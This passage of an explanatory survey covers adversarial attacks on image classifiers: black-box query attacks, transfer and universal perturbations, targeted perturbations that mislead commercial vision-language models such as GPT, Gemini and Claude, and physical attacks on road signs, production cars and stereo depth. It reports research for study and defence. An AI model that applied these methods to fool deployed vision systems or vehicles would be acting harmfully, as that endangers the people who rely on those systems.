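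Hardened models misclassify more unaltered pictures than ordinary models do. The leading hardened model on CIFAR-10 gets 6.4% of them wrong, about thirteen times the error rate of the best ordinary classifier, and on ImageNet the gap is 12.2 percentage points. Some of this gap exists because the hardened models use older network designs. When Bunzel compared each hardened model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of those comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

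Whether hardening a classifier is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If an undefended model misclassifies every attacked image and all mistakes are equally harmful, the leading hardened CIFAR-10 model makes fewer mistakes overall than the undefended one only when more than about 7% of inputs are adversarial. For ImageNet, the threshold is about 16%. Attacks are much rarer than that in most applications, so hardening is worthwhile mainly where a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

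Better attacks could still lower the robust accuracies in the table. RobustBench invites attacks adapted to individual models and aims to show the lowest accuracy that anyone has achieved. Such attacks would be especially informative for MeanSparse, because a step that replaces small variations with a constant has a gradient of zero there. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a synthesis of research on testing, cites several cases in which AutoAttack or earlier tests had been too generous:

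- An attack called Margin Decomposition did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It deals with losses in which the gradient of one term drowns out the other.
- TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.
- Defences that clean pictures with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly.

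A model's robustness also depends on the changes it was trained against. Mądry and colleagues saw the accuracy of their MNIST network drop sharply once the allowed perturbation rose slightly above the 0.3 used in training. Talluri cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. In that benchmark, the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack.

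The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so its figures leave out later defences. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes replacing the final layer of a hardened network with one that measures how far a picture's features lie from a typical example of each class. This raised one leading CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang acknowledges that the design hides gradients, because a small change can make part of the computation jump. He therefore built adversarial examples on two smooth surrogates of the model and also ran Square Attack. Most of the 2018 defences were tested less carefully, but Wang ran these tests himself, and the 76.4% is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's 75.28%. The layer also builds some of its typical examples from the other pictures in the same batch, which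 may give an attacker who controls several of those pictures another way to attack the model.

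## Image classifiers attacked without access to the model

Companies that sell image recognition usually keep the model on their own servers and return only an answer for each uploaded picture, so an attacker has no weights from which to compute a gradient. Some services return a score for every label. In 2018, Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only a few top labels, and Google Photos returned labels without scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, designed a separate attack for each of these three cases.

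They also reported that one service for detecting indecent images charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so a million queries would cost about $2,400. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, note that Google limited users to 1,800 requests a minute, and that a service could treat a burst of nearly identical pictures as fraud. Researchers therefore judge these attacks by the number of queries as well as the success rate.

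### When the service returns scores

An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by finite differences. Take the three-pixel picture again, with brightness now running from 0 to 1. The attacker uploads it with the first pixel 0.01 brighter and calculates a loss of 1.003 from the returned scores. With the same pixel 0.01 darker than the original, the loss is 0.997. The estimated rate for this pixel is

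(1.003 − 0.997) / (2 × 0.01) = 0.3

Estimating the gradient by moving each pixel value up and then down takes two queries per value, so a picture with three values needs six. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values and needs 6,144 queries, or about half as many if the attacker moves each value in only one direction and accepts a less accurate estimate. The Inception v3 network reads 268,203 values per picture, so one gradient needs 536,406 queries. At 1,800 queries a minute, a single step of the attack takes about five hours.

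The attack in *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the gradient for one small batch of pixels, changes those pixels, and then moves on to the next batch, starting with the pixels likely to matter most. The paper reports results comparable to those of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. However, Ilyas and colleagues report that targeted attacks of this kind on an ImageNet classifier take millions of queries.

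Ilyas and colleagues saved most of these queries by changing all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), picks a random direction, measures how steeply the loss rises along it, and multiplies the direction by that slope. It then averages the results over many directions. The true rates for the three pixels are again +0.3, −0.001 and −2. Along the direction (+1, −1, −1) the slope is 2.301, and along (+1, +1, −1) it is 2.299. The average of the two products is

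½[2.301 × (+1, −1, −1) + 2.299 × (+1, +1, −1)] = (2.3, −0.001, −2.3)

These four queries gave the correct sign for every pixel, and PGD uses only the signs. The two directions were a lucky choice. The direction (+1, +1, +1) has a slope of −1.701 and, used alone, would give the first pixel the wrong sign. But multiplying a direction by its own slope always gives a direction in which the loss increases, so a small step along the average raises the loss even if many pixels move the wrong way.

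The test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Inception v3, random target labels and an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. NES made the classifier output the target label for 99.2% of the pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries. One complete finite-difference gradient would take about 46 times as many. At the price quoted above, the median attack costs roughly $22.

If the service returns only the top label and its score, the target label is normally missing from the answer. The attack then starts from a picture of the target class and alternates between moving it closer to the original picture and raising the target label's score. This version succeeded on 93.6% of the pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries. A targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision used the same partial-information method.

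Random search does not estimate a gradient at all. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, draw a direction from a fixed set, try adding it to the picture or subtracting it, and keep a change that helps. Their program takes fewer than 20 lines. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, makes bolder changes. As Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe it, the search begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by the full ε up or down in every colour. It then repeats these steps:

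- Choose a square at a random position and shift each colour inside it to +ε or −ε.
- Query the model and compare the right label's score with that of its closest rival.
- Keep the square if the right label's lead has shrunk, and undo it otherwise.

On a 224 by 224 picture, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide, and later ones are smaller. A bad guess uses one query, however many pixels it covers. Squares work well against convolutional networks, which apply small square filters to a picture, because a square patch completely fills more of these filters than scattered pixels do. Scattering the changed pixels instead raised the average number of queries against one network from 73 to 339.

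Square Attack was allowed up to 10,000 queries per picture to cause any wrong label on ImageNet at ε = 0.05. It failed on 0.3% of the pictures that Inception v3 had classified correctly, and on 0.0% for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The median for VGG-16 was one query, so the stripes that the attack starts with were enough for at least half the pictures. The figures for NES are far worse, but NES had to produce a particular label rather than any wrong one.

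Square Attack also came close to the best white-box attacks on the hardened MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. At ε = 0.3, it reduced the network's accuracy to 88.25% after 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, compared with 88.13% for the best attack with access to the weights.

### When the service returns only a label

When a classifier returns only labels, without scores, a small change to the picture usually leaves the answer unchanged. Ilyas and colleagues estimated a substitute score by repeatedly adding random noise to the picture and checking how consistently the target label remained. At ε = 0.05, the attack succeeded on 90 of 100 ImageNet pictures but needed a median of 2.7 million queries.

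*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture that the model already gives a label the attacker wants. For an untargeted attack, where any label except the original picture's will do, this can be random noise. For a targeted attack, it is any picture of the target class. The attack then follows the boundary between the wanted and original labels. At each step it moves the picture sideways in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original, and then moves it slightly closer to the original. It keeps the new picture only if the label is still one the attacker wants. If far fewer than half of the sideways moves keep such a label, the boundary is too curved for steps of this length, and the attack shortens them.

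On ResNet-50, the attack by Brendel and colleagues changed the original images by a median ℓ2 distance about a third smaller than the Carlini–Wagner attack did and about 15% larger than DeepFool did. Both of those attacks use gradients. Brendel and colleagues also applied their attack to two models from the company Clarifai that recognise brands and celebrities.

Boundary Attack throws away every failed move, although a failure also says something about where the boundary runs. HopSkipJump makes use of both outcomes:

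1. It repeatedly halves the stretch between the current picture and the original until it has found the boundary.
2. It tries about 100 tiny random changes there, adds up those that give the wanted label and subtracts those that don't. The total points roughly straight across the boundary.
3. It takes a large step in that direction, halving the step until the label is the wanted one, and returns to the first step.

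The random changes have to start at the boundary, because further away the classifier would give them all the same answer. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the median ℓ∞ distance from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
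| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Boundary Attack, chosen label | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen label | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

After 20,000 queries, the change was below two brightness levels when any wrong label counted as success, but the median change was still about 23 levels when the attack had to produce a chosen label. The latter exceeds the limit set by Ilyas and colleagues. On CIFAR-10's smaller images, HopSkipJump kept the change within 8/255 for about 70% of its untargeted examples after 1,000 queries. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same rate.

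Many of the remaining queries go toward locating the boundary precisely. *ADBA* (2024) describes a way to compare two directions with fewer queries, without locating the boundary exactly along either one. The attacker tries both at the same distance from the original image, and if only one fools the model, that one is better.

### Attacks built on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker creates adversarial examples using a model they control, then uses them against the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues created synthetic inputs, collected the target model's labels for them and trained a surrogate on those labels. They used the surrogate's gradients to create adversarial examples, which they sent to the target. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of them. Classifiers hosted by Amazon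 and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94%, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that those two attacks used 800 labelled inputs.

The researchers had created these classifiers under their own accounts, so they did not attack anyone's working product. Brendel and colleagues write that the method suits data with little variety within each class, such as handwritten digits, and that nobody had yet shown it to work on more complex natural images.

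Papernot and colleagues found that the surrogate's gradients were correlated with the target's, which helps explain why both models make the same mistake. In a linear model, an attacker needs little correlation. In the earlier example with 150,528 inputs, an attacker who knows the weights raises the score by 23.6. Suppose instead that the attacker uses a surrogate whose weights have the same sign as the target's for only 60% of the inputs, and that all weights are equally large. The attack then raises the score by a fifth as much, or 4.7, because the changes to the other 40% of the inputs lower it. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by about 0.06.

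Adversarial examples built on one model often fool another trained on similar data, even when the models' designs differ. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) cites several researchers who fooled one network with examples built on a very different one. The success rate is hard to predict, though. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a 2017 contest, gives a range from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

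Targeted examples are much less likely to transfer than untargeted ones. An untargeted example only has to leave the region of the correct label, and many directions lead out of it. A targeted example must reach the region of one particular label, and the same direction can lead to different labels in different models. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that untargeted examples transferred easily between large ImageNet networks, while targeted ones almost never kept their target label.

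Their remedy was to attack several surrogates at once. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, gives the search in roughly this form:

minimise −log(α₁p₁(t) + … + αₖpₖ(t)) + λ‖x′ − x‖

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability that surrogate i assigns to the target label, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The first term reaches zero only when every surrogate assigns the target label a probability of 1. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network therefore isn't enough to minimize the term, and one that works on every surrogate is more likely to work on another model. With such ensembles, Liu and colleagues got a large proportion of targeted examples to transfer with their target labels. They also fooled Clarifai's public image classifier.

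Attacking a single surrogate for longer can make transfer worse, because the later steps fit the perturbation to that network's peculiarities. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) addresses this by carrying earlier gradients forward:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁, and then xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁)

If a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign, its contributions to g largely cancel, while a steady gradient builds up. The method is the ordinary iterated attack when μ = 0. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that as the number of steps grows, the momentum attack's success rate levels off, while the ordinary attack's falls. The momentum attack won both the targeted and untargeted categories of the 2017 competition.

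### One perturbation for many pictures

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each image. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would work on almost any image. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current perturbation fails on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that succeeds, then trims the total to the size limit.

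*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) built perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet pictures and tested them on 50,000 others. The perturbations changed the label of more than 90% of the pictures on some networks and nearly 80% on VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives the limit on their size as 4% of the image's size, and adds that about 2,000 training pictures are enough to build perturbations that change more than half the labels.

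These "fooling ratios" count every picture whose label changes, including those the network had already misclassified, so they are not quite attack success rates. An attacker without access to the model would have to build the perturbation using gradients from a surrogate. After that, the attacker only has to add the same perturbation to each new picture, with no queries or further search.

### Commercial models that describe pictures

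Vision-language models, such as recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about a picture in free text. An image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, and a language model uses these to write the answer. The encoders of commercial models are secret, but public ones exist, notably CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. An attacker can alter a picture until public encoders represent it much like a chosen target picture, and then send the altered picture to a commercial model. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows an altered picture of a panda that three commercial models described as a dog.

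Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reported success rates above 90% with M-Attack. They had noticed that failed perturbations looked like evenly spread noise with no recognisable detail. M-Attack therefore crops a random part of the altered picture at every step, usually well over half, enlarges the crop and moves its embedding towards that of the target picture. It averages over three versions of CLIP, which serve as surrogates, and takes 300 steps within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Matching the whole picture at once brought the two pictures' embeddings closest together on the surrogates but did worst on the commercial models, another case of fitting the surrogate too closely.

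On 100 pictures, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% against o1, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Smaller changes to the pictures succeeded much less often. The rate against GPT-4o was 82% when changes were limited to 8/255 and 26% at 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet.

Free-text captions can't be checked against a correct label, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge. The attacked model captioned both the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success. This is a generous standard for a targeted attack, because their instructions to the judge describe scores between 0.3 and 0.5 as the same general theme with different descriptions. They also told the judge not to penalise additional details, so a caption that mentioned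 both the panda and the dog might have passed.

In a larger test with 1,000 images, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 86.8% of the time at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5 and 23.4% at 0.8. An older attack scored only 2% at the 0.3 threshold, so chance agreement doesn't explain these results. The attack often misled the model badly, but the reported rate of "over 90%" depends on the lenient threshold.

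Two re-tests from 2026 used a threshold of 0.5, again with 1,000 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) filters fine detail out of the surrogates' gradients, because that detail tends to be specific to the surrogate. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) matches parts of the two pictures as well as the whole, varies brightness and colour balance during the search, and uses five surrogates.

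| Attacked model | Test | M-Attack | Best attack in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 | Li and colleagues | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Li and colleagues | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yuan and colleagues | 23.4% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yuan and colleagues | 26.8% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yuan and colleagues | 49.2% | 76.8% |
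| GPT-5.5 | Jia and colleagues | 28.5% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Jia and colleagues | 30.9% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Jia and colleagues | 53.5% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jia and colleagues | not tested | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Jia and colleagues | not tested | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jia and colleagues | not tested | 75.6% |

M-Attack itself works less than half as often on the newer GPT models as on GPT-4o, but its success rate on Claude has risen from 5.5% to about 50%. Differences in set-up probably explain little of the change, since both 2026 groups ran M-Attack on GPT-5.4 and got similar rates, 23.4% and 21.9%. The companies don't publish enough about their encoders for anyone to say why the models differ. The best success rate against GPT-5.5 is higher than the best against GPT-4o in 2025, so better attacks have more than made up for the GPT models' added resistance.

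Transfer attacks still depend heavily on ensembles and momentum. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the three surrogates with one, M-Attack's success rate fell to 1% or 2% on all three commercial models they tried. Removing momentum from their own attack lowered its average success rate from 60% to 38%. Targeted attacks also still transfer less often than untargeted ones. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded on open-source models 63.33% of the time with a target and 92.10% without one.

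Letting a model reason before it answers hardly protects it. Turning reasoning on changed the success rate of Yuan and colleagues' attack from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the attack corrupts the model's perception before reasoning begins. Cleaning the image first protects the model more. In a test by Jia and colleagues with 100 pairs and six commercial models, JPEG compression lowered their attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a network trained to remove perturbations lowered it to 58.7%.

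## Road signs and other physical objects

An attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign can usually alter the sign but not the image that the car's camera produces. The pixels in that image depend on the distance, angle, light and lens as well as on the attacker's changes. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe further limits. The attacker can't repaint the background, which changes anyway as the car moves, and printers reproduce only some colours, not always accurately. A change too faint for the camera to record has no effect. Shifts of one or two brightness levels, which are enough to fool a classifier when made directly in an image file, are therefore of little use on a sign.

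### The objection from moving cars

In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial pictures, photographed them with a phone and found that many still fooled a classifier. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that these photographs were taken from a short distance, while a car approaches a sign from far away. If the perturbation works only at some distances, the car can still identify the sign correctly by taking a majority vote over its video frames.

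To test this, they printed 100 photographs of stop signs on A4 paper, each unaltered and in three altered versions, with much larger changes than researchers usually allow. They photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres and ran YOLO, a program that finds and labels the objects in a scene. Of the signs altered with repeated FGSM steps, 32% no longer fooled YOLO at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres. They also attached larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to an actual stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs, though it once labelled one a sports ball in two frames.

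YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so the figures for that distance are based on few signs. The attacks also did not account for a moving camera. Lu and his co-authors left open whether anyone could build an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

An answer came the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, which searches for one altered object that works on average over many views. Write v for a set of viewing conditions, such as a distance, an angle and a level of light, and v(x′) for the picture a camera would take of the altered object x′ under those conditions. With target label t, the search is:

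maximise E_v[ log p(t | v(x′)) ] while E_v[ d(v(x′), v(x)) ] ≤ ε

E_v is the average over conditions drawn at random from a chosen range, and d measures the difference between the pictures of the altered and the original object. The budget therefore applies to what the camera records and not to the surface itself. The search repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of random viewing conditions.
2. Compute the picture of the altered object under each of them.
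3. Average the results and compute the gradient back through the simulated camera to the object's surface.
4. Change the surface a little in that direction.

This is projected gradient descent on an average over many views instead of a single picture. The logarithm penalises patterns that fail badly in some views. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from nearby but 0.001 from far away, and another gives it 0.6 from both. The average logarithms are about −3.5 and −0.5, so the second pattern scores higher in the search, although the first does better from nearby.

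Athalye and his co-authors tested the method on Inception v3 with random target labels. For 1,000 flat pictures, each under 1,000 simulated views, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of views on average. For 200 altered versions of ten three-dimensional computer models, the average was 83.4%. They then had two of the objects 3D-printed and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as a turtle in 2 and as something else in 16. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59, as a baseball in 10 and as something else in 31. It labelled unaltered prints correctly every time.

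A perturbation must be larger to work from more views. The average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the three-dimensional models than for the flat pictures.

### Visible patches

If the change has to be large anyway, the attacker can give up hiding it. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced a small part of the picture completely and left the rest alone. Write A(p, x, l, v) for picture x with patch p at location l, turned and scaled according to v. The search is then:

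maximise E_{x, l, v}[ log p(t | A(p, x, l, v)) ]

The average now also covers pictures and patch locations, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. An adversarial patch is thus a universal perturbation with a limit on its area instead of on the change to each pixel. Pixels inside that area can take any value, which gives the camera a strong signal to record. The attacker also doesn't have to touch the object the classifier should recognise.

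Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how image classifiers learn. A photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most conspicuous item. A patch can be far more conspicuous to the network than any real object. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When a printed patch was placed beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Patches worked much better than pictures of a real toaster, which supports the explanation. Against a phone app that had not been used to create the patch, the patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large share of the picture.

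People can see the patch, but they may mistake it for art, and many systems run without anyone checking their inputs. Training against small ℓ∞ changes does not ensure robustness to patches, because a patch can change pixels by far more than the training budget allows.

### The stop-sign study

Eykholt and colleagues confined their perturbation to the surface of a road sign and made some versions look like graffiti. They also averaged over viewing conditions, but used photographs of real signs as well as simulated changes, because simulation can miss physical effects. They trained two classifiers and gave the attack full access to both. One classified 17 American signs with 91% accuracy. The other was trained on German signs plus the American stop sign and was 95.7% accurate.

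The stationary test used photographs of each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The drive-by test used a phone camera fixed to a car, which started about 250 feet from the sign and drove at up to 20 miles per hour. Every tenth frame of the video was classified. A picture counted as a success only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label and had correctly classified an unaltered sign under the same conditions.

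| Altered sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop sign under a full poster | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with graffiti-like stickers | American | 66.67% | not reported |
| Right-turn sign with altered arrow | American | 73.33% | not reported |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

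The attacks on stop signs aimed to make the American classifier read "speed limit 45" and the German one "speed limit 80". Each success rate in the stationary tests is based on only 15 photographs, so one photograph changes the rate by almost seven percentage points. Some successes were narrow. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the American classifier gave the sign with abstract stickers 37% for "speed limit 45" and 31% for "stop". The graffiti-like stickers failed in five photographs, all taken from 10 feet or closer.

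The experimenters cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. With looser, partly random crops, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell from 100% to 70% on the American classifier and from 80% to 60% on the German one. The American classifier still gave some wrong label to 90% of those pictures and the German one to 100%, which may be just as dangerous for a stop sign.

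### Finding the sign first

A car's camera records a whole street, so the car needs a detector, a program that draws boxes around objects and labels each box. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, October 2017) tested two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the stop-sign study. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

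Lu and colleagues argued that cropping explained the difference. Cropping a picture to the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the earlier tests had not really shown that the stickers worked across distances and angles. A detector's boxes are never exact, so the pattern shifts slightly within the box from frame to frame. The detector also uses the sign's surroundings, which cropping removes. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

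By December 2017, three of the four had themselves reported fooling both detectors (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). Some of the examples were physical, but the perturbations had to be large. The stop-sign group announced its own success in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) and gave the measurements the next year. *ShapeShifter* (2018) adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN for a targeted attack.

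Hiding a sign from a detector is harder than changing the label of a crop. YOLO v2 divides the picture into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 1,805 in all, and one confident box is enough to reveal the sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, therefore minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

loss = max over all boxes b of p_b(stop sign)

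Their early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture, so they also averaged over the sign's position and rotation. They built the attack on YOLO v2 and transferred it to Faster R-CNN. The table gives the share of video frames, taken from 30 feet away or closer, in which the detector found no stop sign.

| Altered sign | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
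| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These rates count every frame in which the detector found no stop sign, including any in which it would have missed an unaltered one. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), lists the share of objects missed in this way as the "disappearance rate", one of several measures for detectors.

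A majority vote over these frames would have missed the sign with YOLO v2 but found it outdoors with Faster R-CNN. Lu and his co-authors had in mind a vote that would also include frames from more than 30 feet away, which these videos leave out. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only a detector, not a car's full control system.

In the reverse attack, they put stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, which made YOLO v2 detect nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

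### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States, but did not say which result belongs to which car. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign, including the one on YOLO v2 above, and built each on two surrogate detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations of attack, surrogate detector and pair.

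The researchers tested each combination by driving past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on top of a parking structure in sunny weather. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to know about it. Attacks failed in all three runs for 28 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Both successful attacks were on the same car's stop-sign recognition, and neither worked on that car's speed-limit recognition.

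Three failures in a row are weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time. But 84 failures in 90 runs leave little doubt that these attacks generally fail on production cars.

Memory offers a partial explanation. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign. Such a car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed during the whole approach. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in stretch i. Then:

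- hiding a real sign succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ
- making a false sign appear succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, it hides a real sign in all five 3% of the time and makes a false sign appear in at least one 97% of the time. An average over frames would give 50% for both.

Wang and his co-authors used a version of these formulas to recalculate the success rates of the three hiding attacks with full access to the detector. The rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. The first attack, on YOLO v2, hid the stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car could still detect and store it. For transfer to six other detectors, the average rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, which is much closer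 to the result on the cars. All three papers also contained attacks that make false signs appear. Wang and his co-authors recalculated the transfer rate of one of these with memory and got 64.2%. Memory therefore protects against hidden signs but makes false ones more dangerous.

The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but a pattern that fools a detector at one distance may well fool it at the next. Hiding would then succeed more often than the product suggests. Memory can't explain all of the results on the cars, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on stop signs, and the only car that any attack fooled has it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the surrogates probably matter at least as much as memory.

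### Stereo depth

Cars and robots also use cameras to judge distance. A stereo system compares pictures from two cameras side by side and measures how far each point shifts between them, a quantity called disparity. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, depth is inversely proportional to disparity:

depth = k / disparity

The constant k depends on the lenses and the gap between the cameras. If k is 120 with disparity in pixels and depth in metres, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. The system has to find the same point in both pictures, and a repeated pattern has several points that look alike. If stripes repeat every three pixels, a match that is one stripe off gives a disparity of 15 or 9, and the object seems to be 8 or 13.3 metres away. Errors grow with distance. A one-pixel error can make an object 40 metres away seem to be 30 metres away.

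The University of Florida's announcement *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes attacks that exploit this ambiguity. Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models and found the same weakness in all of them. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of the patterned vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place can be enough, and ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker. The announcement gives no success rates.

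Unlike the road-sign attacks, which depended on what a particular network had learned, this one exploits a geometric problem that every stereo system has to solve. That may be why it affected such different systems. The team's defences also address the matching itself, by changing conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid the wrong match, and by modifying the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

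Other attacks on stereo depth optimise the pattern against a model. *DepthVanish* reports that repeated textures that mislead depth estimates in digital tests do poorly as printed patches, but that arranging the same textures differently made them much more effective in print. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) simulated how a texture covering an object looks from both cameras, so the attack accounts for the difference between the two views. Some of their textures make the object blend into the background in the depth estimate.

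A second camera isn't a reliable check on the first. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched glass cover over only one lens of a commercial stereo camera, and the combined depth estimate was still wrong.

### How well digital success rates predict physical ones

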